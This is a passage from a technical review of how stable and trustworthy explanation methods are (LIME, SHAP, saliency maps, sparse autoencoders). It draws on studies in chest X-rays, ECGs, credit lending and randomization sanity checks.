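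One cause of the instability in their test was a badly chosen kernel width, the σ in LIME's weighting formula. A wider kernel gives more samples a substantial weight, which makes the explanation more stable but less local. *OptiLIME* (2020) therefore looks for the kernel width that gives the most stable explanation while the linear model still fits well. For images, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proves that the weights in LIME's explanations converge as the number of samples grows. But the number of samples its guarantee requires grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels, so doubling the superpixels multiplies it by at least 128.

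### Sampling error in SHAP

SHAP has another source of randomness. It fills in the features treated as unknown with values from a set of records called the background, which is often a random sample of about 100 records. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that confidently predicted that an applicant in German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants, was a bad credit risk. In one run, SHAP's top three reasons were the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In another run on the same model and applicant, they were savings, checking account status and credit history.

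SHAP values vary less with a larger background. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) explained a model trained on intensive-care records and found that the total variance for age was 153 with 100 background records, 22 with 500 and 11 with 1,000. The typical error with 1,000 records was therefore a little over a quarter of the error with 100. Larger backgrounds take longer, though. Even with 100 records, Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 loan cases once.

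Summarising the background data takes less computation, and a common way to do it is to replace the records with a few cluster centres found by the K-means algorithm. Hwang and colleagues found that this reduced the variation between runs, but the explanations could differ sharply from those computed with the full training data. A method called CTE, which picks a more representative sample, could bring the SHAP values of different runs closer together, but their rankings varied about as much as with random sampling. Explanations could also be inconsistent when the model's predictions were confident.

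Someone who has only one run can still check whether its ranking is reliable. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test whether the top-ranked feature has the largest true score, allowing for the fact that it may have ranked first partly by luck. If a run gives the top two features scores of 0.10 and 0.08, with errors of 0.03, the p-value is 0.64, so the order could easily be chance. With the same scores and sixteen times as many samples, the p-value is about 0.06.

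Adding samples and repeating this test until it succeeds raises the chance that it succeeds by luck. Goldwasser and Hooker use a sequential test that corrects for this, and a second algorithm that calculates how many more samples each uncertain pair needs. A user can then ask for a set of top features that is correct with 90% probability. The guarantee assumes that the errors are roughly normal and independent. It also covers only the ranking that unlimited sampling would give, which may not describe the model well.

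### The same task, with a retrained model

More samples can't remove differences that come from the model itself. Suppose a lender's table contains the same income twice, once in dollars and once in thousands of dollars. A model can use either column, or some of both, and make identical predictions for every applicant. Retraining with a different random seed may produce a different one of these models. The attributions would then differ, though each would be faithful to its own model. Correlated features create a milder version of the same problem, which the impossibility theorem of Caraker and colleagues covers.

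Hwang and colleagues compared the two sources of variation by changing one random seed at a time. They retrained the model with a fixed explainer seed, then kept one model and drew new background samples. The models included decision trees, random forests and neural networks. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the two small datasets, with 988 and 392 records, with exceptions for some models. Background sampling caused more disagreement on the two large ones, with about 45,000 records each. A likely reason is that a model can fit a small dataset in more ways. A bank with a large dataset might therefore do best to focus on sampling. A hospital with a few hundred patients may get different explanations from every retrained model, however carefully it computes them.

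The separation is incomplete on German Credit, because SHAP also samples subsets of the 16 features there, and Hwang and colleagues could not fully control that randomness. The choice of measure also matters, because the plain distance between two lists of SHAP values often made them look similar even when their top features differed.

Changing the type of model has a similar effect. Zhou and colleagues used S-LIME to explain how a support vector machine and a neural network, both more than 90% accurate, classified the same breast cancer case. S-LIME selected different features for the two models, even though it had removed much of the sampling noise. Tests of medical saliency maps in 2020 also found low agreement between maps from separately trained networks.

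### Chest X-rays before and after fine-tuning

Retraining also includes updating a model that already works. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. Each network had already learned to recognise everyday objects. They trained only the final layer for the first ten passes through the X-rays, then fine-tuned the whole network for the next ten.

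They compared heatmaps from the eighth pass with heatmaps from the nineteenth. By then, all three networks had an AUC above 99%, where AUC is the chance that a model scores a random image of a class above a random image from outside it. They used only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times, so that a heatmap wouldn't change just because a network had corrected a mistake.

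The heatmaps came from LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two variants of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM gives every cell of a feature map its own weight, while Grad-CAM++ gives each feature map a single weight based on higher-order derivatives. Elangovan and Ting marked the part of each heatmap above 20% of its maximum. They then divided the area marked both before and after fine-tuning by the area marked at either time, so a score of 1 means the region did not move. The average scores were:

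| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

The model with the most stable explanations is InceptionV3 with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that nobody should call a model's explanations stable without naming the method that produced them. They want conferences to require results from at least two methods.

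These averages make the reversal look more solid than it is. They give rare classes extra weight, so tuberculosis, with 141 test images, accounts for 53% of each score. Tuberculosis contributes 0.083 to InceptionV3's lead with LayerCAM, and the other four classes, which together slightly favour DenseNet201, reduce that lead to 0.078. When every image counts equally, the lead shrinks to 0.019, which is negligible by the paper's own statistics. Pneumonia is the only class in which the ranking of the two networks reverses.

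For COVID-19 images, the choice of method affects InceptionV3 more than DenseNet201. InceptionV3's score falls from 0.720 with LayerCAM to 0.404 with Grad-CAM++, while DenseNet201's falls only from 0.825 to 0.818. Elangovan and Ting hypothesize that DenseNet201 is more consistent because each of its layers receives the output of all earlier ones.

The ranking also depends on how one compares the heatmaps. Elangovan and Ting report the correlation between the heatmaps before and after fine-tuning, which for both methods ranks the three networks in the opposite order to the overlap score. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 has the highest overlap but a correlation of only 0.22. Two heatmaps that are both above the threshold almost everywhere will overlap well even if their correlation is low, which may explain part of the difference.

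It is also unclear how much of the change counts as instability. Fine-tuning raised InceptionV3's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.767 to 0.965. A network that has improved so much may well use different parts of the image, and a faithful heatmap should show that. The experiment used one training run per network, so it can't show how much a new random seed would change the results. It also compared only two closely related methods, so it can't show whether methods such as SHAP or integrated gradients would rank the networks differently.

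### The disagreement problem

People who use several explanation methods often find that the methods give conflicting answers about a single prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 (84%) had met such conflicts. All 25 worked for American technology or financial companies and already used these methods in their daily work. Later papers often cite the 84% figure, and Elangovan and Ting attribute it to a "large practitioner study". The interviews show that the problem is familiar to regular users, but the sample is too small and selective to estimate how common it is in general.

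All but one of the 25 thought that the raw scores of different methods weren't comparable. They cared about which features came out on top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The last column applies them to the earlier loan example, in which the order of five features went from A, B, C, D, E to D, C, B, A, E:

| Measure | What it counts | Value in the loan example |
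|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that both explanations contain | 0.67 for k = 3 |
| Rank agreement | The same, but only features in the same position | 0 for k = 3 |
| Sign agreement | The same as feature agreement, but only features with the same sign | 0.67 for k = 3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Features with the same position and sign | 0 for k = 3 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation over chosen features | 0 |
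| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same relative order | 0.40 |

Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They used enough samples for the explanations to stabilize, so random variation between runs can't explain much of the disagreement between methods. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations in multiple cases. Disagreement was stronger on German Credit, which has more features. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words.

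For images, the rank correlation between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored the same superpixels, was 0.90. The correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, was 0.001.

A separate survey asked people to choose between conflicting explanations. When they saw a disagreement involving Kernel SHAP, they chose it 67% of the time, compared with 7% for gradient times input. About a third of the reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation matched the person's intuition better. In their own work, 14 of 19 respondents had met disagreements. Half of those 14 relied on personal rules of thumb, about a third had no way of resolving the conflict, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness. (The paper gives the size of this survey as both 24 and 25.)

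Some researchers reply that the methods measure different things and need not agree. As in the investor example, two rankings can differ and both be correct. The COMPAS results partly support this view. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other.

This reply is a good reason not to treat agreement as a test of correctness. But it only helps people who know which question each method answers, and many of the survey's respondents chose by reputation or intuition. A loan applicant who receives a list of "main reasons" usually doesn't know which method produced it. The reply also doesn't explain why two runs of SHAP list different reasons, since both runs address the same question. Elangovan and Ting accept that methods measure different things and argue that this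 makes it more important to test several of them.

Another response is to train the model so that the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to the training objective, which lets developers control how much the methods disagree. This would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. The impossibility theorems show that SHAP and integrated gradients can both fail to reveal how a model responds to small changes.

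### Sparse autoencoders and random seeds

Random seeds also affect sparse autoencoders, a newer tool for studying language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that analyzes a language model's internal activity rather than scoring the words of an input. It learns to rewrite that activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can name, and some hope to list all the features a model uses.

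Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether such a list is unique. They trained autoencoders on the same language model with the same data in the same order, and changed only the random starting weights. They paired each feature of one autoencoder with its closest available counterpart in another. They counted a feature as shared if the weights that detect it and the weights that write it back both matched those of the same counterpart, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

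Two autoencoders trained from different random seeds on Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, had about 131,000 features each but shared only 30% of them. Two autoencoders trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Many of the unshared features were hard to interpret, but not all. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases.

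Earlier results had looked better. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared two seeds and reported that its training runs were robust to the change. Paulo and Belrose point out that previous studies used smaller autoencoders of an older type, which penalizes activity. In their own tests, runs with different seeds also shared more features with this type than with the newer TopK type, which keeps only a fixed number of features active. Overlap increased with longer training but fell with larger autoencoders, so the problem may grow as researchers study bigger models.

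Autoencoders with a low overlap may still have found the same information. Two axes can describe every point on a flat surface, and so can the same two axes after a rotation. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) find in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that unstable features often work like these axes, with different seeds recovering the same small space of activity but dividing it into different features. The stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's activity and preserve its predictions, while each unstable feature has only a weak effect. An autoencoder that misses many of another's features may therefore lose less information than the 30% figure suggests. A researcher who finds an interesting feature should still check that it reappears under another seed before treating it as part of the model.

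## Studies on medical images and lending data

Some medical studies compare heatmaps with the areas that radiologists have marked as diseased. This tests localization, meaning how well a map locates the disease, but doesn't directly test whether the map shows what the model used. Suppose a network learns to recognise a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) by the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. A faithful map would highlight the tube, much of which can lie outside the area a radiologist marks, so the map could score poorly even though it correctly shows what the model used.

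*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes shortcuts of this kind in networks trained on chest X-rays. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) list three possible causes of poor localization: a flawed model with a faithful map, a sound model with an unfaithful map, or a failure of both. In the first case, the map is useful because it exposes the flaw. They call the second a "nightmare scenario", because people might reject a model that works. The localization score alone doesn't show which of the three is the cause.

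### Eight methods tested on chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, used two public collections of chest X-rays. The pneumothorax collection had 1,068 test images, 246 of which showed the condition, and the pneumonia collection had 1,486, with 601 positive cases. They tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, a smoothed version of integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM (a combination of the previous two) and XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients but scores whole regions. They checked four things:

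- localization
- sensitivity to the model's weights, or whether the map changes when random numbers replace what the network learned
- repeatability, or how similar the maps are for two separately trained networks of the same design
- reproducibility, or how similar they are for networks of different designs (InceptionV3 and DenseNet121)

The localization score uses each pixel's attribution to predict whether the pixel lies in the marked area. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie in the marked area, and recall is the share of the marked area that the map highlights. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, and a perfect score is 1.

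Arun and colleagues compared the maps with two alternatives. The first was a network trained to locate the condition. They used U-Net, which outlines regions, for pneumothorax and RetinaNet, which draws boxes, for pneumonia. The second was the average of all the marked areas in the training and validation images, which is the same for every patient.

| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
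|---|---|---|
| XRAI (best saliency method) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients (worst) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of the marked areas | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to localize | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI was the only method that clearly beat the average of the marked areas, which ignores the patient's own X-ray.

The comparison with U-Net and RetinaNet is less damaging to the saliency methods, because those networks were trained on images with the diseased areas marked, while the classifiers were trained only on whether the disease was present. It supports using a localization network to locate the disease, as Arun and colleagues recommend, but it is weaker evidence about how well the maps explain a classifier.

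XRAI also had the best repeatability, with an average SSIM of 0.643 on pneumothorax and 0.836 on pneumonia. SmoothGrad had the worst, at 0.176 and 0.270. Changing the network's design lowered XRAI's scores to 0.487 and 0.754. But XRAI failed the weight test on both datasets, while Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM passed it on both.

Every method failed at least one of the four criteria, but some came much closer to passing than others. On pneumonia, by the easier comparisons alone, XRAI failed only the weight test, and Grad-CAM and guided Grad-CAM failed only localization. The easier comparison for repeatability and reproducibility was an SSIM of 0.5, which Arun and colleagues describe as the midpoint between similar and dissimilar. This threshold is fairly arbitrary, since SSIM can also be negative. The U-Net's SSIM of 0.976 probably overstates how well its outputs agree.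 A pneumothorax usually fills a small part of the image, so most of each output is nearly blank, and SSIM counts matching blank areas as agreement.

The choice of measure also affects which method looks best. In *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) had used rank correlation on the pneumonia data and found that Grad-CAM gave the most similar maps across the two network designs. XRAI ranked first in the larger study, which used SSIM.

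### The gap between heatmaps and radiologists

Radiologists don't draw identical outlines, so a perfect score isn't a realistic target. Saporta and colleagues therefore measured agreement between radiologists as a human benchmark. Two radiologists drew reference outlines for ten findings on chest X-rays, and three others marked the same images. The researchers tested seven methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, integrated gradients, Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT, LRP and occlusion.

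The researchers used two measures. Overlap is the area that two outlines share, divided by the total area they cover. The hit rate is how often the heatmap's most important point lies inside the reference outline. The two measures can give conflicting results for the same image. In one example, the heatmap for fluid around the lungs had an overlap of only 0.078, but its most important point was inside the reference outline.

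Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 generally did best, but its overlap averaged 26.6% below the human benchmark and its hit rate averaged 29.4% below. The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2% for overlap and 65.9% for hit rate. Grad-CAM had significantly better overlap than the radiologists on two findings, atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid). Its hit rate wasn't significantly better than theirs on any finding.

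Grad-CAM located abnormalities least accurately when they were small, elongated or irregular in shape. Saporta and colleagues suggest that its low resolution is the cause. X-rays are usually about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell in Grad-CAM's 14 × 14 grid covers about 143 pixels in each direction, and a small lesion can fit inside one cell.

Accurate predictions didn't guarantee good localization. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the model had an AUC of 0.969, but the heatmap's brightest point was on the device only 35.7% of the time. Localization tended to be better when the model was more confident, though the rank correlation across all findings was only 0.285.

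These results come from ensembles of 30 networks. The best single network had lower overlap than the ensemble for all ten findings, so a hospital that runs one network would probably see a larger gap. The comparison with radiologists also leaves out diseases that the model missed. Saporta and colleagues conclude that saliency maps aren't yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

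### Medical heatmaps under noise, attack and retraining

Neither study altered the X-rays to see whether the maps would change. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues ran this test on skin photographs, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays, using four convolutional networks and four vision transformers. Their attack resembles the top-k attack of Ghorbani and colleagues and changes each pixel value by at most 2 levels out of 255.

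For skin photographs and ResNet-50, the average SSIM between the original and new maps was:

| | Attack | Lower contrast | JPEG compression | Speckle noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Model's accuracy | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Grad-CAM++ was stable under lower contrast but not under the attack. SmoothGrad's score was nearly the same however the image was altered, and this is roughly true for the other three convolutional networks too. Much of the change in its explanations may therefore come from the random noise that SmoothGrad itself adds. Running SmoothGrad twice on unaltered images would be a simple way to check.

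The results for lower contrast are the easiest to interpret because the model's accuracy barely changed. Compression lowered accuracy from 0.91 to 0.77, and speckle noise lowered it to 0.73, so the model must have changed its prediction for at least 14% and 18% of the images, respectively, and some of the heatmaps should have changed too. But lower contrast could also disrupt heatmaps. ConvNeXt's accuracy stayed at 0.93, yet the SSIM for Grad-CAM++ was only 0.58.

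Repetto and colleagues also propose an agreement score meant to tolerate small shifts. It blurs both maps slightly, rescales each to add up to 1 and measures how much the two distributions differ. Under attack, the plain gradient for ResNet-50 scores 0.75 on this measure, compared with an SSIM of 0.29. They interpret this as a sign that the overall structure survives. But by their formula, two unrelated maps of evenly spread random noise would score about 0.9, so a score of 0.75 is weak evidence that any structure survived.

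On the vision transformer ViT, the attack hardly affected AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers. Its SSIM stayed between 0.92 and 1.00 on the three datasets, while the SSIM of LibraGrad, the other method for transformers, fell to between 0.27 and 0.59. A stronger attack might still succeed against AttnLRP.

According to Repetto and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues earlier showed that the reverse attack also works on medical images. This attack changes the model's classification but not how the explanation looks.

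The most extensive retraining test in medicine uses electrocardiograms (ECGs), traces of the heart's electrical activity. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) trained ten networks for each of nine diagnoses, changing only the random starting weights. The average AUC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. They then applied 12 attribution methods to all 90 networks.

For most methods, maps of the same ECG from differently initialized networks had an average correlation of 0.41 to 0.65. SmoothGrad was the most consistent at 0.82, and guided Grad-CAM the least at 0.29. Equally accurate networks may rely on different parts of the trace, so some of the variation could reflect real differences between them. SmoothGrad's consistency is less impressive than it looks, because its maps kept some resemblance to the originals even after the researchers randomized all of a network's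 weights.

### A radiologist's ratings of 3D scans

An MRI or CT scan consists of many slices, so a heatmap has to point to the right slice as well as the right place within it. Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues (2025), in *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, compared Grad-CAM maps from a 3D ResNet with attention maps from their own transformer. Attention maps show how much weight the transformer gives to each slice and patch. A co-author with five years of clinical experience rated 150 maps per model without knowing which model had produced them. The table gives the number of maps, out of 50 in each cell, that passed:

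| Scan | ResNet: right slice | ResNet: centre of the lesion | Transformer: right slice | Transformer: centre of the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI | 23 | 0 | 40 | 26 |
| Chest CT | 14 | 0 | 49 | 28 |
| Knee MRI | 0 | 0 | 47 | 3 |

The transformer's maps were much better, but they pointed to the centre of the lesion in only 57 of 150 cases. In the knee scans, the correct slice was highlighted in 47 of 50, but the exact spot was right in only 3. A doctor who saw the correct slice highlighted could easily trust the exact spot as well.

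The experiment changed the model and the explanation method together, so its results don't show which caused the improvement. Better predictions probably don't explain all of the improvement. On breast and chest scans, the two models' AUCs differed by only 0.03, yet none of ResNet's maps located the centre of a lesion. Müller-Franzes and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and that using several radiologists would have strengthened the evaluation.

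### Criteria proposed by FDA researchers

Four researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, have proposed a more systematic evaluation. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, recommend checking four properties in this order:

1. consistency, their term for stability
2. plausibility, which they measure against what experts have marked
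3. fidelity, their term for faithfulness
4. usefulness, or whether the explanation helps a doctor do the task better or faster

Developers can test the first three on existing data. Usefulness requires a study with medical professionals, so Lago and colleagues would test it only for explanations that have passed the other tests.

The researchers tested the first three criteria on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. Because the images were synthetic, they knew exactly where each lesion was without relying on anyone's outline. When they varied the X-ray dose and rotated the images, the heatmaps changed noticeably, although the model's accuracy stayed stable. They also compared two methods, Ablation-CAM, which removes parts of the model to measure what each contributes, and Eigen-CAM, which extracts the main patterns in the feature maps. Ablation-CAM located the lesions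 better and had higher fidelity.

Testing plausibility before fidelity has a serious drawback. Lago and colleagues describe a flawed classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by patient information in the background of the image. A map that highlights this information has low plausibility but high fidelity, so developers who reject implausible explanations before testing fidelity will discard the map that could have revealed the flaw. Lago and colleagues also say that plausibility and fidelity need independent evaluation, which seems a better rule than their sequence.

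The framework is a research proposal, not a binding FDA requirement. It sets no pass marks, so developers who use it must define and justify thresholds for each application. Saporta and colleagues mention that in Europe, some people argue the General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Such a right wouldn't by itself determine how stable the explanation has to be.

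### The reasons owed to a rejected applicant

US federal law requires lenders to disclose the "principal reasons" for denying credit, as FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) explains. FinRegLab, a nonprofit that tests new technology for the financial sector, notes that regulatory guidance discourages listing more than four or five factors. Lenders can choose how to identify the factors and don't have to say how or why each one counted. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stressed that lenders should validate tools used to explain complex models, but it didn't specify a technique, a validation method or an accuracy threshold.

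Because the list is so short, a feature that slips from fourth to fifth place may disappear from the letter, even if its score has hardly changed. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* points out that the letters also help people challenge decisions based on inaccurate data. Suppose a credit file contains a late payment that belongs to someone else. If the letter mentions late payments, the applicant has a reason to check the file. If another run of SHAP ranks income and loan size first and the letter leaves out late payments, the applicant may never find the error.

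Two SHAP runs on the same applicant in the German Credit dataset had no top-three reasons in common. Hwang and colleagues advise treating a single run as one draw from a range of possible explanations, not as an authoritative answer. Switching methods can also change the reasons. On the same dataset, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that three versions of SHAP chose the same ten most important features, but LIME chose only six of them.

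FinRegLab and two Stanford professors, Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, tested explanation tools from seven companies and several open-source ones on four credit card models. The models ranged from a logistic regression with more than 40 features to a neural network with several hundred. To test a tool's fidelity, they changed the features it identified as important and measured the effect on the model's prediction. They compared this with the effect of changing random features or features closely correlated with the identified ones.

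Changing the features named by the best tools affected the prediction more than changing other features did. With the worst tools, it had less effect and sometimes moved the prediction in an unexpected direction. The difference between good and bad tools was usually greatest on complex models. Many tools based on SHAP did well, but some didn't, perhaps because of differences in implementation and sampling. No tool was best for every regulatory task.

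The tools with the highest fidelity also tended to agree more about which features mattered. Agreement improved substantially when the researchers grouped related features, such as payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late. For example, one tool might give income a score of 0.12 and the three late-payment features 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08. Another might give income the same score but the late-payment features 0.20, 0.04 and 0.03. The top individual feature is income for the first tool and 30-day late payments for the second, but late payments as a group come first for both, with a total score of 0.27.

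Many lenders already group features to produce simpler reasons, so grouping is a practical way to make the letters more stable. But it also makes them less specific. An applicant who reads only "late payments" doesn't know which record to check. FinRegLab uses "consistency" to mean agreement between different tools on the same model, so these results don't show whether a lender's reasons would stay the same if the tool were run again or the model were retrained.

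### SHAP rankings in retrained credit models

Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, used data on 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan to train 100 models with the same settings but different random seeds. The models were almost equally good at predicting default, with AUCs between 0.774 and 0.781. For each model, Lin and Wang added up each feature's absolute SHAP values over all accounts and ranked the features by the total. Some features kept nearly the same rank in all the models and others didn't, depending on how important the feature was.

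To measure the agreement between the rankings, they used Kendall's W:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of rankings and n is the number of features. Each feature's total is the sum of its ranks over all the rankings, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical. W is easy to misread with only a few rankings. In the earlier loan example, where two explanations ranked five features with a correlation of 0, W is 0.5. For 100 unrelated rankings, it would be about 0.01.

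*When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026) used the same measure, W, to compare SHAP rankings from financial fraud detection models across 30 random samples of 200 test cases. W was 0.991 for XGBoost, a model built from decision trees, but only 0.496 for an LSTM, a neural network for sequences. The LSTM's W corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.48 between pairs of samples. The paper concludes that the XGBoost rankings are stable enough for the documentation called for in US banking guidance and advises caution with the LSTM.

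A third model, a graph neural network, had a perfect W of 1.000. But its SHAP values referred to 64 numbers computed inside the network, not to the 431 original features. A bank couldn't cite those numbers in a letter, however stable their ranking was.

Both studies rank features by their importance over many cases, while a rejected applicant needs the reasons for one decision. Averaging over thousands of accounts can hide large changes in individual explanations. If retraining makes income more important for half of the applicants and less important for the other half, income's overall rank may stay the same while many of the rejection letters change. A lender would have to generate explanations for the same applicants again, with new samples and with retrained models, and count how often the stated reasons change to find out how stable its letters are.

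## Randomization tests: plausible heatmaps from untrained models

A randomization test checks that an explanation changes after researchers destroy what the model learned, whereas a stability test checks that it stays the same after a change that shouldn't matter. If a heatmap looks the same for a trained network and an untrained one, it can't contain information about what the network learned, and at most reflects the image and the network's architecture.

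Stability tests and randomization tests catch opposite faults. A map that never changes is stable but fails every randomization test, while a map of fresh random noise passes those tests but isn't stable. Real methods can also do well on only one kind of test. For example, XRAI's chest X-ray maps were repeatable but failed the weight test.

### Destroying the weights or the labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two such tests in 2018. For the weight test, they took a trained network and replaced the weights of its top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers. They recomputed the heatmaps, randomized the next layer down, and continued until the whole network was random, which took 17 stages on Inception v3. In a variant, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others as they were, to find out which layers an explanation depends on.

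The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as random weights replaced the learned ones. The guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed on any of the networks, whichever layers were random. In one example, a network had learned to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. Its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for the same network with completely random weights, so a doctor could not have told from the map whether the network had been trained.

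For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten 3 might carry the label 7. They trained a network on these images until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of them. It could only do this by memorizing the labels, and it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

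The maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, many scores changed sign, but the digit remained clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

### Why the bird stays visible

The most important result for judging heatmaps by eye comes from the weight test on a photograph of a junco, a small bird. In the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, the bird was still recognisable after many layers had been randomised. But the signed rank correlation with the original maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, so by that measure the new maps were no more similar to the originals than random noise would be. Someone who looked only at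 the pictures would probably have accepted both the original and new maps as evidence that the network recognised the bird.

The bird stays visible because both methods multiply by the input. Integrated gradients multiplies by the difference from the baseline, which for a black baseline is the brightness of the pixel. Suppose a bright pixel has a value of 0.9 and a dark one 0.05, and both have a gradient of 0.4. Their scores under gradient times input are 0.36 and 0.02. If randomizing the weights changes both gradients to −0.5, the scores become −0.45 and −0.025. The signs have flipped, but the bright pixel's score is still much larger in magnitude. If a heatmap shows only the size of each score, the photograph is therefore visible whatever the weights are.

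The measure of similarity can hide the change too. An earlier workshop paper, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, reported that trained and random networks produce similar explanations both visually and by the numbers. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, that paper, examined the result for integrated gradients on handwritten digits. They found two causes:

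- **Black pixels.** Nearly 80% of a typical digit image is black, and with a black baseline these pixels score zero for any network. Such shared zeros raise the rank correlation. Two lists of random positive numbers have a correlation above 0.8 if they share zeros in half of their positions.
- **Missing signs.** The workshop paper compared absolute values. With the signs kept, the correlation dropped to 0.0.

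When Sundararajan and Taly kept the absolute values but left out the black pixels, the correlation levelled off at around 0.4. They got almost the same correlation, 0.424, by multiplying each digit by two different lists of random numbers and comparing the products. The remaining similarity therefore comes from the digit, not from anything the network learned.

Sundararajan and Taly blame the similarity between heatmaps from trained and random networks on how the maps are drawn. Using absolute values gives the same colour to evidence for and against a class, so they recommend showing positive and negative scores separately. Rescaling each map to the full range of brightness also hides that the scores add up to almost zero once the network is random. They claim only that the workshop paper by Adebayo et al. had not shown integrated gradients to be untrustworthy, not that the method is trustworthy.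 The two groups largely agree on the facts, and a user who sees an ordinary absolute-value heatmap has the same problem whether the method or the drawing is at fault.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) compared integrated gradients maps with and without the multiplication in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*. As they randomized an Inception network, the average SSIM between the old and new maps was about half as high without the multiplication as with it. The averages cover only ten images, but the difference is large.

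Text gave a different result when Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated the test with a BERT model that classifies film reviews. The typical similarity was close to zero whether or not the scores were multiplied by the input. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, which has no visible pattern like the outline of a bird. The program also adds up the scores over that list, so positive and negative scores tend to cancel. The input is therefore visible mainly in maps for images. Kokhlikyan and colleagues advise users to compute their maps with and without the multiplication and compare them.

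### Why untrained networks can draw edges

Guided backpropagation doesn't multiply by the input, so its failure must have another explanation. Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Measured by SSIM, the maps most similar to the edge detector's output came from guided backpropagation and its variants, whose maps also hardly changed under randomization.

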